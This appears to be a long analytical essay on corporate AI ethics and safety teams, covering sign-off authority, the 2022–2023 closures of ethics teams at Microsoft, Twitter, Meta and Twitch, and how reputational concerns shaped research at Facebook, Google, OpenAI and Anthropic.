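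The reviewer could take the remaining problem to a vice-president. But a former ethics employee told Ali and colleagues that sometimes no vice-president would back the team if it got in the way of a launch. The reviewer decides not to use up goodwill on an appeal she will probably lose. The tool goes on sale with a drop of 12 places, and the full repair goes on a list for the next quarter. Then a reorganisation moves the engineer to another product, and the new team doesn't know why the item is on the list. Persuasion removed more than half of the fault, but the launch date determined the size of the repair, and nobody decided that a drop of 12 places was acceptable.

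If the reviewer has sign-off authority, the product manager cannot launch without her signature, so he has to ask what would satisfy her. She then has to answer the engineers' awkward question about thresholds, and she settles on a drop of no more than three places. The quick repair doesn't meet that limit. The manager can launch three weeks late, sell the tool without its ranking feature, or ask an executive to overrule her, in which case the executive has to take responsibility for a known fault. The fault now reaches customers only if someone makes an effort to let it through, whereas it reached them by default when the reviewer could only persuade.

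The reviewer's authority has drawbacks too. If her threshold were too strict, the company would lose three weeks of sales over a difference that hardly affects anyone. Product managers might learn to describe their products in ways that avoid a review. The reviewer may also approve things she shouldn't if the vice-president in charge of the product decides her promotion. Hadley and colleagues' interviewees saw similar dangers in giving one person the decision, including conflicts of interest, overwork and disruption when that person leaves. They generally preferred a committee.

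Even with a committee, two weeks' notice would leave little time for a review. At one financial organisation in the study, a complex approval took between two weeks and a month. The main benefit of sign-off authority may therefore come with the next product, when a manager who has missed one launch date asks for a review early enough for the designers to change their plans.

### How much the interviews prove

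All the interview samples are small, and the participants chose whether to talk. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get their 25 interviews, and many refused because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers. Hadley and colleagues contacted 35 people and interviewed 17. Unhappy staff may have been more willing to take part, which would make the findings too negative, but the agreements could also have kept people with the worst stories from talking. Resentment is unlikely to explain everything in the interviews, since participants described most of their colleagues as agreeable.

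A more serious problem is that the studies rarely include the people ethics staff were trying to persuade. A product manager who ignored a recommendation may have had a good reason, and the researchers usually could not check whether the flaw was real or the proposed fix sensible. The interviews may also miss successes. Metcalf and colleagues point out that companies rarely talk about products they decided not to launch, and employees bound by confidentiality agreements can't say much about them either.

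The review boards do not prove that formal authority works either. The five with decision-making power were all in health or finance, where organisations also face strict regulators and have long experience of managing risk. Almost everyone in the study struggled to define success for a board, and one financial organisation relied on the absence of public failures as its measure. Without a better measure, nobody can tell whether the boards with power caught more faults than the advisory ones.

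The early interviews are also getting old. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies published up to August 2025 and found that companies had moved since 2023 from improvised efforts by individual enthusiasts towards specialist jobs, compulsory checks and oversight boards. Five of its nine authors work for Microsoft Research, so they know the subject well but also have a stake in it. At some companies, documenting a model's behaviour now counts towards an employee's performance targets, a kind of recognition that interviewees in 2019 had mostly wished for.

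Yet nearly all the papers in the review mention that this work gets less organisational support than building and releasing AI systems. Formal rules don't always help. Some studies of finance, healthcare and human resources found companies that required fairness testing on paper but rarely assigned it to people with the right expertise. In the invented case, a reviewer who didn't know how to test for career breaks would have approved the tool on time.

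Interviews were the main method in 106 of the 161 studies, and only two studies ran controlled experiments. The tasks researchers examined most often were fairness testing, explaining models' decisions and writing documentation. Staff who test whether a model will help with weapons may have more influence than staff who do these tasks, because the possible harm is much greater, or they may have less, because the danger is harder to demonstrate.

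### Does the department matter?

Rakova and colleagues' interviews suggest that reviewers without formal powers would have trouble in both policy departments and research labs, since a very mixed group of staff commonly complained about depending on personal relationships. The findings can't show whether a reviewer in a policy department has less influence than one in a research lab. The study covered eight kinds of job, including law, policy, engineering and product management, but it had only two to six people in each, mostly reported their answers together, and left out anyone whose role was purely research.

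Ethics staff had not agreed on where in the company they belonged. Metcalf and colleagues' interviewees saw overlaps with legal, policy, research, content moderation and several other departments. They also debated whether to report to an executive who mainly handles internal matters, such as the chief technical officer, or one who deals more with the outside world, such as the chief lawyer. One interviewee said that as companies mature, responsibility for ethics moves from engineering managers to boards, senior executives and lawyers. These people have more power, but he thought they were often trying to protect the company from risk.

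An in-house audit lead at a social media company described the same trade-off to Costanza-Chock and colleagues. The lead called risk and compliance "the safest place for us to live" but also the worst, because everybody hated working with that department and no one who owns a model likes getting an email from a lawyer. Being disliked seriously handicaps a team that has to wait for invitations, but it matters much less if nobody can launch without the team's approval. An advisory team might therefore do better among the engineers, while a team with sign-off authority might do better in compliance.

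## Budget categories and layoffs

The right to hold back a launch can help a safety team get faults fixed, and it may also give the company a reason to keep the team during layoffs. In 2022 and 2023, Microsoft, Twitter, Meta and the streaming site Twitch closed ethics teams, several during mass layoffs. People often cite these closures as proof that such teams are cut first.

### How managers choose what to cut

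In a typical round of layoffs, the chief executive and the head of finance set a target, such as 5% of jobs, and divide it among the divisions. Each division head then ranks the division's projects. Projects that earn money, are required by law or are needed for an upcoming launch go near the top. Managers may prefer closing one small team to taking one person from each of ten teams, because it is quicker and easier to explain.

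Some companies describe this ranking openly. When Meta announced 10,000 job cuts in March 2023, it also planned to cancel more low-priority projects (Meyer, 2023, *Microsoft's A.I. ethics layoffs send a worrying signal*). Fortune (2024) reported that the cuts at Microsoft affected areas that were "taking a back seat" to the competition over AI products.

An advisory ethics team does badly in such a ranking. Rumman Chowdhury, who led one at Twitter, told the Washington Post in a story republished by Prasashan that companies saw AI ethics as "a cost center, not a revenue center". Payroll is a cost centre too, but closing the payroll office would cause problems within a month, while a company that closed its advisory ethics team could still launch its next product on time and might even launch it sooner. Reggie Townsend, who runs data ethics at the software company SAS, said in a report by IBM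 that ethics work has to add to profit or it looks like charity, and "charity doesn't get funded for very long".

### A team that costs $10 million a year

A hypothetical example shows why a company might close a safety team that is well worth its cost. Suppose the team costs $10 million a year and lowers the yearly chance of a $2 billion disaster by one percentage point. The company would bear $200 million of the damage through fines, compensation and lost customers, and people outside the company would bear the other $1.8 billion.

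The company's expected saving is 1% of $200 million, or $2 million a year. The team costs $10 million, so it leaves the company $8 million worse off. Society's expected saving, including the company's, is 1% of $2 billion, or $20 million, twice the cost of the team. A finance director who looks only at the company's accounts will close the team, and outsiders will lose an average of $18 million a year. For the company to break even, it would have to bear half the damage instead of a tenth, or the team would have to lower the risk by five percentage points.

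In practice the finance director doesn't know that the yearly risk is 1%. Each budget shows the team's $10 million cost but not the disasters it prevents. If the company closes the team, there is only about a 10% chance that a disaster the team would have prevented happens within ten years. A manager who stays for three years has a 97% chance of leaving before such a disaster happens, and will probably remember the closure as a sensible way to save money.

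Now suppose that no product may ship without the team's approval, and that the company expects this year's new products to earn $300 million in their first twelve months, or nearly $6 million a week. Closing the team still saves $10 million a year, but it also stops every launch until the company hires replacements. A two-week delay would cost more than the saving, so the finance director will keep the team without having to judge the risk of disasters.

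But the rule protects the team's existence better than its work. Five people who approved everything might cost $2 million and would satisfy the rule just as well, so a company under pressure has a reason to keep the sign-off but cut the testing. The protection also depends on who made the rule, because a vice-president who can abolish the rule can then abolish the team.

### Microsoft closed one team and kept another

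Microsoft had an ethics and society team in its AI organisation, under John Montgomery, the corporate vice-president of AI. It also had an Office of Responsible AI, which writes the company's rules for responsible AI. Natasha Crampton, who runs the office, said in Microsoft's *Reflecting on our responsible AI program* (2023) that she reports to Brad Smith, the company's president. Smith oversees Microsoft's legal and public-policy work.

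Microsoft's ethics and society team was largest in 2020, when it had about 30 people, including engineers, designers and philosophers, according to Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*. Its members showed product designers how to apply the office's principles. A former employee said people often couldn't relate those principles to their own products. The team also invented a role-playing game to help designers imagine possible harms. By 2022 it was studying the risks of putting OpenAI's models into Microsoft's products, and had written a memo about an image generator.

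In October 2022 a reorganisation left the team with about seven people. Montgomery explained the decision at a staff meeting, and Platformer obtained the audio. He said that Satya Nadella, the chief executive, and Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, were applying "very very high" pressure to get OpenAI's newest models to customers quickly. One employee asked him to reconsider, because the team was worried about what it saw as the company's significant negative effects on society. Montgomery refused, but said the team was "evolving" and would not disappear. Microsoft transferred most of the members to other parts of the company, and those who stayed said they were too few to carry out their plans. On 6 March 2023 Microsoft told them in an online meeting that it was closing the team.

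Eight weeks later, Crampton published an account with a different emphasis. She wrote that Microsoft had moved former members of the team into its user research and design groups, and had invested in the team behind its Azure OpenAI Service, which includes models such as GPT-4. Closing what was left of the team affected seven people. She said Microsoft had found that responsible-AI work spread better through the company under this structure. Both explanations may be true, but the audio is better evidence about the October decision, because Montgomery was answering the people affected and probably didn't expect the public to hear it. Scott's role is also awkward for Microsoft, because he was pressing for speed while he and Smith chaired the council that oversaw responsible AI.

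Saving money was probably not the main motive. If each of the seven people cost $400,000 a year, closing the team saved less than $3 million, while Platformer put Microsoft's investment in OpenAI at $11 billion. But a manager who has to cut a set number of jobs may not care how little each one saves. Microsoft shrank the team in October, apparently because of pressure to move faster, and by March it was small enough to close easily.

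Microsoft laid off everyone left on its ethics and society team, but this was only roughly 5% of its full-time responsible-AI staff. That is close to the rate for the whole company, which was cutting 10,000 of about 221,000 jobs, or 4.5%. The 5% estimate comes from adding the seven people laid off from the team to the 129 whom Crampton counted as working full time on responsible AI that May. It relies on Microsoft's own count and assumes no hiring or other losses between the layoffs and May.

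The programme then grew. Crampton's wider count, which included people who did responsible-AI work as a core part of another job, was nearly 350. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2024) lists more than 400 people after the second half of 2023, over half of them full time. Fortune reported that Microsoft's total headcount fell by 2% that year. Some of the new full-time staff attacked models to find their weaknesses, and others assessed whether products were ready to launch.

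The Office of Responsible AI survived, and at the time of the closure a spokesperson told Meyer that it reviewed sensitive uses of AI and was growing. From July 2025 to June 2026, Microsoft's staff supported more than 450 such reviews, along with nearly 2,500 pre-release reviews of generative-AI products and features, according to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026). Smith and Scott still lead the council, and the programme's leaders regularly meet a committee of the board. These totals show that reviews became a routine part of launching a product, though not how many releases the reviewers delayed.

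Microsoft closed the team that sat with the product developers and kept the office that reported to its policy chief. Someone who thinks it is dangerous to put safety work in a reputation function would have predicted the opposite. The office's part in reviews may have protected it, as in the invented example, and so may Smith's seniority and the office's usefulness in dealing with governments. One company's history is not enough to tell these explanations apart.

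Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology in Berlin, told Meyer that Microsoft's efforts were "probably not long-term stable" without the central team. The number of reviews in 2026 is evidence against that prediction. However, the ethics and society team also created rules where none existed and asked questions that weren't on any form, and the number of reviews doesn't show whether anyone still does this.

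### Twitter, Meta and Twitch

Elon Musk completed his purchase of Twitter in late October 2022. About a week later, the company laid off all but one of the 18 people in Chowdhury's team, which audited its algorithms for bias. The team was called META (Machine Learning Ethics, Transparency and Accountability) and was unrelated to Facebook's parent company. Gizmodo (2022) reported that Twitter also closed its human rights team, which investigated abuse of journalists, activists and dissidents. Twitter expected to lose around half of its roughly 7,500 employees. The company told staff by email that the cuts would put it "on a healthy path".

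If Twitter had laid off half its employees at random, the chance of losing at least 17 of those 18 people would have been about one in 14,000. The Washington Post later put the company-wide cut at three-quarters, which raises the chance to about 4%. But managers tend to keep or close whole teams, so neither figure proves that they singled out ethics. Butler's *Big Tech layoffs are hitting diversity and inclusion jobs hard* cites a former employee who said that Twitter's diversity team, which also earned no revenue, shrank from 30 people to two, nearly the same rate of loss.

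Twitter is a poor guide to what happens elsewhere because it changed owners, and a new owner with firm opinions about a team may close it whatever its budget category. *Microsoft and Amazon have cut their AI ethics teams* (Bove, 2023) reports that META's members already knew Musk meant to eliminate the team and rushed to publish months of research before he took over.

Meta mostly moved people to other teams. In September 2022 it disbanded Responsible Innovation, a group of about two dozen engineers and ethics researchers that had developed under a vice-president of product design. Meta told Bove that most of them were still at the company, working directly with product teams. It had also begun to spread a separate Responsible AI unit across its product groups. In November 2023 The Information, a technology news site, reported that Meta had split up what was left of this unit and sent most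 of its members to the generative-AI product team.

Meta also closed a team that had nothing to do with ethics. VentureBeat reported that the company's November 2022 layoffs, which cut 13% of the workforce, included all of Probability, a 50-person machine-learning research group. Its members built tools to make other engineers more productive in the long run, and a former member called the work "orthogonal to everyday software production". The group was highly technical, and other researchers were surprised that Meta would let its members go. Most of the Responsible Innovation staff, by contrast, kept their jobs.

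In March 2023 Twitch, which Amazon owns, laid off about 400 of its 2,500 employees, or 16%. It closed its small responsible-AI team, which it had set up a year earlier to examine its algorithms. Bloomberg Law's *Twitch Cuts in Safety, AI Ethics Raise Concerns Among Ex-Workers* (2023) reported that Twitch also laid off about 15% of the staff who monitored abusive and illegal behaviour, close to the rate for the whole company. Twitch has to deal with abuse every day, but nothing on the site stopped working when the AI team closed.

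The work apparently suffered more at Twitch than at Microsoft. A former member of the team told the Washington Post that colleagues who had worked on the issue as part of other jobs had moved to other topics. Twitch had made all its AI product teams accountable for bias, according to a Financial Times article reproduced by Creatori di Futuro as *Big tech companies cut AI ethics staff, raising safety concerns*. That accountability might not change much without specialists or time set aside for testing.

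| Team | Department | Size | Date of closure | Jobs lost or moved | Company's reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, ethics and society | AI organisation | About 30 in 2020, about 7 from October 2022 | March 2023 | 7 lost; most others moved in October 2022 | The work spreads better from inside product teams |
| Twitter, META | Probably engineering | 18 | November 2022 | 17 lost | Company-wide cuts to put Twitter "on a healthy path" |
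| Twitter, human rights | Unclear | Unclear | November 2022 | All lost | Same as for META |
| Meta, Responsible Innovation | Product design | About two dozen | September 2022 | Most moved | Staff would work directly with product teams |
| Meta, Responsible AI | AI, then spread across product groups | Unclear | November 2023 | Most moved | Staff would be closer to product development |
| Twitch, responsible AI | Unclear | A handful | March 2023 | All lost | The wider economy |

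### Cuts in 2025 and 2026

Fewer of the more recent cases have been clear closures. Meta laid off risk reviewers in October 2025 after automating part of their work. In 2026 OpenAI moved the seven members of its mission alignment team to other jobs, and Google transferred about 90 people from DeepMind to global affairs. *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* (Dent, 2026) covers the disputed closure of the team that assessed catastrophic risks from OpenAI's models. If the report is right, having a technical mandate and a name without the word "ethics" did little to protect the team.

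The job market may have worsened for people who call themselves AI ethicists. Lisa Talia Moretti, who advised British companies on adopting AI, found in October 2024 that jobs in the field "had fallen off a cliff", according to The Star's *AI ethicists were supposed to be a booming job category* (2025). One person's search is weak evidence, but *The Structural Failures Thwarting Responsible AI Development* (2025) also reports that jobs focused on ethical technology fell from 58% of all responsible-technology jobs in 2021 to 8% in 2025.

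The number of ethics jobs could have stayed the same only if the whole field had grown about sevenfold in four years. Some jobs probably did disappear, although the category also includes diversity specialists, whom companies were cutting for reasons unrelated to AI. Others may have survived under titles such as "AI governance lead", which would remove them from the count without necessarily changing the work.

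### Do ethics teams close sooner than others?

Most of what outsiders know about these teams comes from news stories, and journalists have little reason to write about an ethics team that still exists. Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI appeared in news coverage in March 2023 mainly because Microsoft had closed a different team.

Suppose 100 companies each have an ethics team and a user-research team of the same size. In a bad year, ten teams of each kind close. Reporters cover eight of the ethics closures, because readers worry about AI, and one of the user-research closures. Someone counting the reported closures would conclude that ethics teams are eight times as likely to close, although both kinds closed at the same rate.

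The job losses were also small in absolute terms. Information Age's *AI ethics staff layoffs across big tech bring safety concerns* put them in the dozens, among tens of thousands of layoffs across the industry. Companies had so few ethics staff to begin with that the low number doesn't show they spared them. Google's 12,000 redundancies included some people who worked on AI ethics, according to an inside source, but the company said it could not say what proportion.

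Comparisons within a single company avoid some of this bias. Twitch's ethics team fared much worse than the staff who monitored abuse, and Twitter's fared about as badly as its diversity team. Microsoft's full-time responsible-AI staff lost jobs at roughly the company's average rate, and most of Meta's Responsible Innovation staff fared better than the researchers on its Probability team. These results are mixed, and some bias remains because journalists chose these cases after an ethics team had closed.

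The closures give some support to the claim that small central teams are easy to close when they only advise, but almost none to the idea that putting safety teams in a reputation department leads to their closure. Twitter's human rights team may have belonged to such a department, but most of the closed teams seem to have sat with engineers or product staff. Google's RESIN stopped being a separate team after at most two years in the policy department. Microsoft's office, which reports to the executive responsible for policy, has lasted since 2019. With only one clear case on each side, the department's effect on a team's survival remains unknown.

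Frequent transfers also make it hard to tell whether safety work has survived a layoff. A specialist who moves to a product team may test more products than before, or may spend most of the week on ordinary design work. Companies describe a transfer as continuity, while headline writers tend to describe it as a closure. Finding out which is right would require checking what the specialist was doing a year later.

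### The data that would settle it

A better study could follow the research that has counted diversity staff, who, like AI safety staff, work in small teams with no revenue. Revelio Labs, a workforce data company, studied more than 600 US companies that had laid people off since late 2020. Fortune (2023) reported that 33% of diversity roles at these companies had turned over, compared with 21% of other roles.

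That gap is large, but layoffs account for only part of it. Revelio Labs' *Cutting Costs at the Expense of Diversity* notes that diversity roles tend to have higher turnover at all companies, so part of the gap would probably exist even in a good year. UNLEASH (2024), a human-resources publication, reported that resignations mattered as much as cuts, and that turnover was much higher than the fall in headcount because companies replaced some of the leavers. Revelio also found a median team size of three people, so a single resignation could remove a third of a typical team.

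News coverage can suggest deeper cuts than headcounts show. US companies in the Russell 3000, an index of large and small listed firms, had about 6,000 diversity roles at the start of 2017 and a little over 13,000 in July 2022, according to ESG Dive. By 2025, after three years of news about companies abandoning the work, the number had fallen about 15% to just under 11,000, still over 80% more than in 2017. Revelio Labs' *The Rise and Fall of DEI in Corporate America* (2025) reports that 38% of those who left diversity roles stayed with the same employer in a different function. Meta's and Microsoft's transfers would look similar in such data.

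An equivalent study of AI ethics teams would need a list of every such team at a fixed set of companies, including teams that never made the news. It would record each team's size, age, department, budget category and distance from the chief executive every year, and whether any launch needed the team's approval. It would also need the same details for other cost centres at those companies, such as accessibility, user research and basic research. Researchers could then compare similar teams in each round of cuts, and separate layoffs from resignations and transfers. Testing records might show whether the teams' work continued.

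Public career profiles could provide some of this data, but many ethics staff have titles such as "designer" or "program manager", and profiles rarely mention a budget category. Company personnel and finance records would be much better, but companies have little incentive to share them.

The small number of ethics teams also makes closure rates hard to compare. Suppose that 10% of ordinary cost-centre teams close each year and that the true rate for ethics teams is 20%. By the usual statistical standards (a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference), researchers would need about 200 team-years of data for each group. For ethics teams, that could be 20 companies with one team each, followed for ten years. Researchers would need more data if the years from a single team resemble each other. Microsoft started earlier than most companies, and it dates its responsible-AI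 efforts only to 2017.

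## How concern for reputation changes what safety teams work on

A safety team can spend its time on the wrong problems even if it keeps its staff and budget. Critics of putting safety work in a policy or communications department often expect this. An executive in charge of a company's reputation hears mostly about harms that journalists, officials and customers have noticed or soon will.

Such a manager has most reason to worry about harms that outsiders can see, that will happen soon, and that people can trace to the company. An obscene picture from an image generator meets all three conditions, because anyone can post it within minutes and name the product. When a fraudster uses a chatbot to write more convincing letters, the victims may never learn that AI was involved. And if relying on chatbots makes people worse at their jobs over ten years, nobody will be able to say which company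 did most of the damage. A manager can ask in good faith which problems matter most and still overlook most of the people who could be hurt.

### Two ways to rank the same risks

An invented example shows how much the company's ranking of risks can differ from everyone else's. A safety team has time to work on only one of two risks this year. Risk A is that the company's chatbot insults a religious group and screenshots spread. Risk B is that criminals use the chatbot to shut down a hospital network's computers.

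| | Risk A: insulting answers | Risk B: hospital attack |
|---|---|---|
| Chance this year | 30% | 0.5% |
| Cost to the company if it happens | $5 million | $50 million |
| Cost to others if it happens | $1 million | $1 billion |
| Expected cost to the company | $1.5 million | $0.25 million |
| Expected cost to others | $0.3 million | $5 million |

A team that ranks risks by their cost to the company puts A ahead of B by six to one, while ranking them by harm to other people puts B ahead by almost 17 to one. B is also larger when both kinds of cost are added together, at $5.25 million against $1.8 million for A. The company's own ranking would change only if a hospital attack cost it more than $300 million, six times the figure in the example.

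The gap widens when managers stay only a few years and attacks are hard to trace. If the yearly chances stay the same, a manager who stays for three years has a 66% chance of having to explain at least one Risk A incident and a 1.5% chance of having to explain a hospital attack. If investigators would trace the attack to this chatbot only one time in five, and the company would pay nothing otherwise, the expected cost of Risk B to the company falls to $50,000.

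The example leaves out how hard each risk is to reduce. If a week's work would eliminate A and nobody knew what to do about B, it would make sense to start with A. A real team may also have years of screenshots to help it estimate the chance of A, but no past cases to help it estimate the chance of B. This gives a manager who already prefers A a respectable reason to stick with it.

### "Brand damage" at Microsoft

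Green (2021), in *The Contestation of Tech Ethics*, reports that Microsoft and Google's parent company, Alphabet, have warned investors in official filings that unethical products could harm their reputations and finances. Green also cites an outside researcher who worked with Twitter on reducing harassment. After the project stalled, the researcher came to think that Twitter cared more about deflecting criticism than about solving the problem.

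Microsoft's ethics and society team, which the company closed in March 2023, tried to use concern for Microsoft's reputation to get a product changed. In 2022 it examined Bing Image Creator, which used OpenAI's DALL-E model to make pictures from written prompts. Testers had found that a prompt with just an artist's name and a medium, such as painting or sculpture, produced images that were almost impossible to tell from the artist's own work. In a memo whose details Platformer obtained, the team warned of "brand damage" to the artist and of "negative PR to Microsoft" when artists complained, and asked for a remedy before the problem hurt Microsoft's brand. The team suggested blocking the names of living artists in prompts and creating a marketplace that would offer an artist's work for sale when somebody searched for the artist's name.

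Employees said Microsoft did neither of these things before it launched the tool in a handful of countries that October. Microsoft said it had modified the tool before launch to address the memo's concerns, and that the memo had prompted more work by its responsible-AI team. Both accounts could be true if Microsoft made other changes, but nobody can judge whether those changes helped artists without knowing what they were.

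The memo is better evidence of how the team argued than of how it chose its subject. Its members also wrote that it was "ethically suspect" to give users full ownership of images that copied existing works, and that few artists had probably agreed to let anyone train a model on their pictures. They seem to have cared about the artists but written about the brand because executives would read the memo, much as staff in the interview studies asked their colleagues what ProPublica might find. Still, when a team argues about complaints, the remedies tend to be aimed at complaints. Blocking artists' names would have stopped the most obvious copies, but the model would still have learned from the artists' pictures.

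This team worked among engineers in Microsoft's AI organisation, so safety staff can evidently feel that they should talk about reputation even when they don't work in a reputation department.

### Facebook's choice of problem

The Facebook case is stronger evidence that a company's interests can determine what a safety team studies. *How Facebook got addicted to spreading misinformation* (Hao, 2021) profiles Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, who designed the company's early recommendation algorithms and later led its Responsible AI team. According to Hao, management steered the team towards studying bias, meaning algorithms that treat some groups of users worse than others, and away from how Facebook's algorithms helped spread misinformation and hate speech. *Social Engagement vs Social Good*, a summary of the article by the education company DeepLearning.AI, states that Facebook's managers obstructed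 Quiñonero's attempts to reduce the harm.

The reason was largely commercial. Facebook makes more money when people spend more time on it, and inflammatory posts hold their attention. TechYes' *Go read this story on how Facebook’s focus on growth* quotes Hao's description of how Facebook treated new machine-learning models: "If a model reduces engagement too much, it's discarded." A model that suppressed popular falsehoods could easily reduce engagement enough to be discarded, while making an algorithm equally accurate for men and women need not reduce it at all.

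Hao also thought that work on bias helped Facebook politically, at a time when Republicans were accusing it of bias against conservatives and lawmakers were considering new rules. A former researcher told Hao that Facebook's policy staff took fairness to mean that a misinformation model should not affect conservatives more than liberals. According to the researcher, they once used fairness, an idea from safety work, to block a detector of medical misinformation that had reduced the reach of anti-vaccine campaigns.

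The case doesn't quite match the prediction that reputation leads teams to visible harms. Misinformation was among the most visible harms on Facebook. Green recalls that after the 2016 US election many commentators, and Hillary Clinton, blamed the company for Donald Trump's victory. A team guided only by publicity would have worked mostly on misinformation. Bias had the advantage that Facebook could reduce it without giving up much growth. Green sees a similar preference across the industry, and quotes a study of ethics work in Silicon Valley in which companies looked for practices "which the organization is not yet doing but is capable of doing". The prediction should probably be amended to say that concern for reputation draws teams to embarrassments the company can fix with little sacrifice to its business, and may leave others alone even when they are highly visible.

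The team's focus on bias could have been an ordinary division of labour. Facebook had other staff working on misinformation, and discrimination by an algorithm that serves billions of people deserves specialists. Numlock News, a newsletter that interviewed Hao, said more cautiously that the focus "may ignore other, more important problems" with the algorithms that earned Facebook its money. The focus would be easier to justify if another team could change those algorithms, but the rule about engagement suggests that no team could if the change drove away too many users.

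### Google's sensitive topics

Google's Ethical AI group worked in the research division, but in 2020 the company gave its legal, policy and public relations teams a say in research there too. Reuters' *Google told its scientists to 'strike a positive tone' in AI research* (2020) describes a new review for "sensitive topics", which three employees said began in June. Google asked researchers to consult these teams before starting work on subjects such as face analysis or the categorisation of people by race or gender. The list also included bias in Google's own services, self-driving vehicles, recommendation systems, the oil industry, China and COVID-19. Google explained on an internal page that "seemingly inoffensive projects" increasingly raised "ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues".

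In at least three cases Google asked authors not to cast its technology in a negative light. One paper was about recommendation systems, which YouTube uses to choose what people see next. Shortly before publication a senior manager told its authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but not to hide from the real challenges. The draft had raised concerns that these systems could promote disinformation and lead to political polarisation, according to Reuters. The published version said the systems could promote accurate information, fairness and diverse content.

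Google declined to comment on the story. A company is entitled to check what its employees publish about its products, and the manager's message was fairly mild on its own. But if the published paper described benefits where the draft had given warnings, the changes went well beyond tone.

A review can also affect which projects researchers start, even if it never forbids one. In the spring of 2020, shortly before the new policy, Timnit Gebru of the Ethical AI group wanted to study data released to the public by Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, to learn whether a pedestrian's skin tone affected how well the technology detected them and how it handled people who use wheelchairs or canes. Bloomberg's *Google Turmoil Exposes Cracks Long in Making for Top AI Watchdog* reports that Google's lawyers asked the group to speak to Waymo first. Waymo's employees then asked why the researchers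 were interested in skin colour and what they would do with the results, and the meetings lasted for months.

Waymo said it wanted any conclusions to be "reliable, meaningful and accurate". The group eventually got permission to proceed, but Gebru's dismissal in December interrupted the study. When work resumed, Waymo would still decide whether the researchers could publish the study.

Whether a car failed to see certain pedestrians was an important question, because such a failure could kill them, but it was slow and tiresome to pursue. A researcher who needs two publications a year will notice that studying another company's data involves fewer meetings with lawyers. If enough researchers choose outside data for that reason, a group employed partly to examine its own company's products will gradually examine them less, without anyone telling it to.

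In February 2021 Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, gave the legal department a permanent role in sensitive research. He also told the ethics researchers to offer solutions when they raised problems. Google said this meant discussing existing techniques, and that Dean did not expect them to invent new ones. That is good advice for most research papers, but it is harder to follow for someone who has found a harm that nobody knows how to fix.

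Disputes over what Google's researchers may say have continued. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) reported in November that DeepMind employees in London were growing frustrated with legally binding limits on what they could tell the public about AI.

### OpenAI's economists

The problem is sharper in economic research, because a finding that AI will replace many workers could be true, important and bad for an AI company's business. OpenAI's economic researchers originally belonged to its AGI Readiness team, which Miles Brundage led. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI disbanded that team in October 2024 and spread its staff among other teams. The economists moved under Ronnie Chatterji, the company's new chief economist.

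In late 2025 the magazine WIRED reported that OpenAI had become "more guarded" about publishing its economists' negative findings, such as data on the jobs that AI might replace. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI in a Bad Light* relays the story and adds that at least two employees had reportedly left over the conflict. One of them, Tom Cunningham, wrote in a parting internal message that the economic research team was more or less working as OpenAI's advocacy arm. He then joined METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied in a memo to staff that the company should still talk about hard subjects, but that it should build solutions as well as publish research because it was putting AI into the world. Dean had given Google's ethics researchers much the same advice.

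The findings that OpenAI allegedly held back have not become public, so outsiders cannot tell whether managers suppressed sound results or rejected weak ones. The team's later work offers a small clue. *The AI Jobs Transition Framework*, which the team published in April 2026, combines what AI can do, where people remain essential, how demand responds to lower costs, and how people already use ChatGPT. The economists concluded that 18% of American jobs were at "relatively higher risk" in the near term. Morningstar's *Even OpenAI's top economist thinks the AI job apocalypse is overstated* presented this as a reply to gloomier forecasts and described the share as "just" 18%. But the United States has about 160 million jobs, so 18% is nearly 29 million.

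A company determined to hide bad news would probably not have published that figure. But an advocacy department can publish accurate figures, including some alarming ones, and still run only the studies most likely to reassure people, and nobody outside the company will notice the studies it never started.

Outside economists could look for such gaps if they had the data, but most of the data on how people use ChatGPT belongs to OpenAI. The company now runs a research exchange that supports selected economists in what it calls "independent inquiry". Their independence will depend on whether they can publish unwelcome results without OpenAI's permission. The company's own economists acknowledge in *The “How” and “Why”*, a newsletter post, that a small team in an AI lab can't be "the sole source of truth". The post lists the distribution of economic power and recursive self-improvement (AI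 that helps to build better AI) among their subjects. Both topics are uncomfortable for OpenAI, which counts against the idea that the team avoids everything awkward.

### Anthropic's institute

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has put similar research in a public-facing unit separate from its policy department. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported on 11 March that the company was forming the Anthropic Institute under Jack Clark, a co-founder who had run its policy work and was becoming head of public benefit. The institute combined three existing teams. The Frontier Red Team looks for the limits of what the models can do, Societal Impacts studies how people use them, and Economic Research tracks their effects on jobs. The Decoder's *Anthropic launches internal think tank to study AI's impact on society* put the institute's staff at around 30. Public Policy, which promotes the company's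 positions on issues such as export controls and infrastructure, got its own head, Sarah Heck.

Anthropic says the institute's goal is to tell the world what the company learns as it builds its models, and promises that it will report "candidly". This addresses part of the problem that arose at Google, because a unit created to publish has a strong case for being allowed to publish. But such a unit will also be tempted to choose subjects that interest its audience. Sustained work on a danger too sensitive to describe in public might be easier to defend in an ordinary research department.

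A company would have reason to publish some of the red team's work whether it cared more about safety or about sales. SiliconANGLE reports that in one project the team used Claude to search the code of the Firefox web browser for security flaws, and later tested whether the model could find ways to exploit them by itself. Publishing this research warns people about a serious danger and also shows customers that Claude is very good at reading code.

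At Google, by contrast, the responsibility team that left DeepMind in 2026 shares a department with the company's lobbyists. Anthropic separates the two functions, which should make it easier to publish results that the policy staff dislike. A good test would come if Clark's economists found evidence supporting a tax or regulation that Heck's team opposed.

### When embarrassment helps

Staff who appeal to a company's reputation may have no other argument that works. Green quotes a senior researcher at a technology company as saying that people who regard an ethics process as an obstacle without value "literally will not do it, because they do not have to". A memo about the brand that leads executives to change a product helps artists more than a memo about artists' livelihoods that executives ignore.

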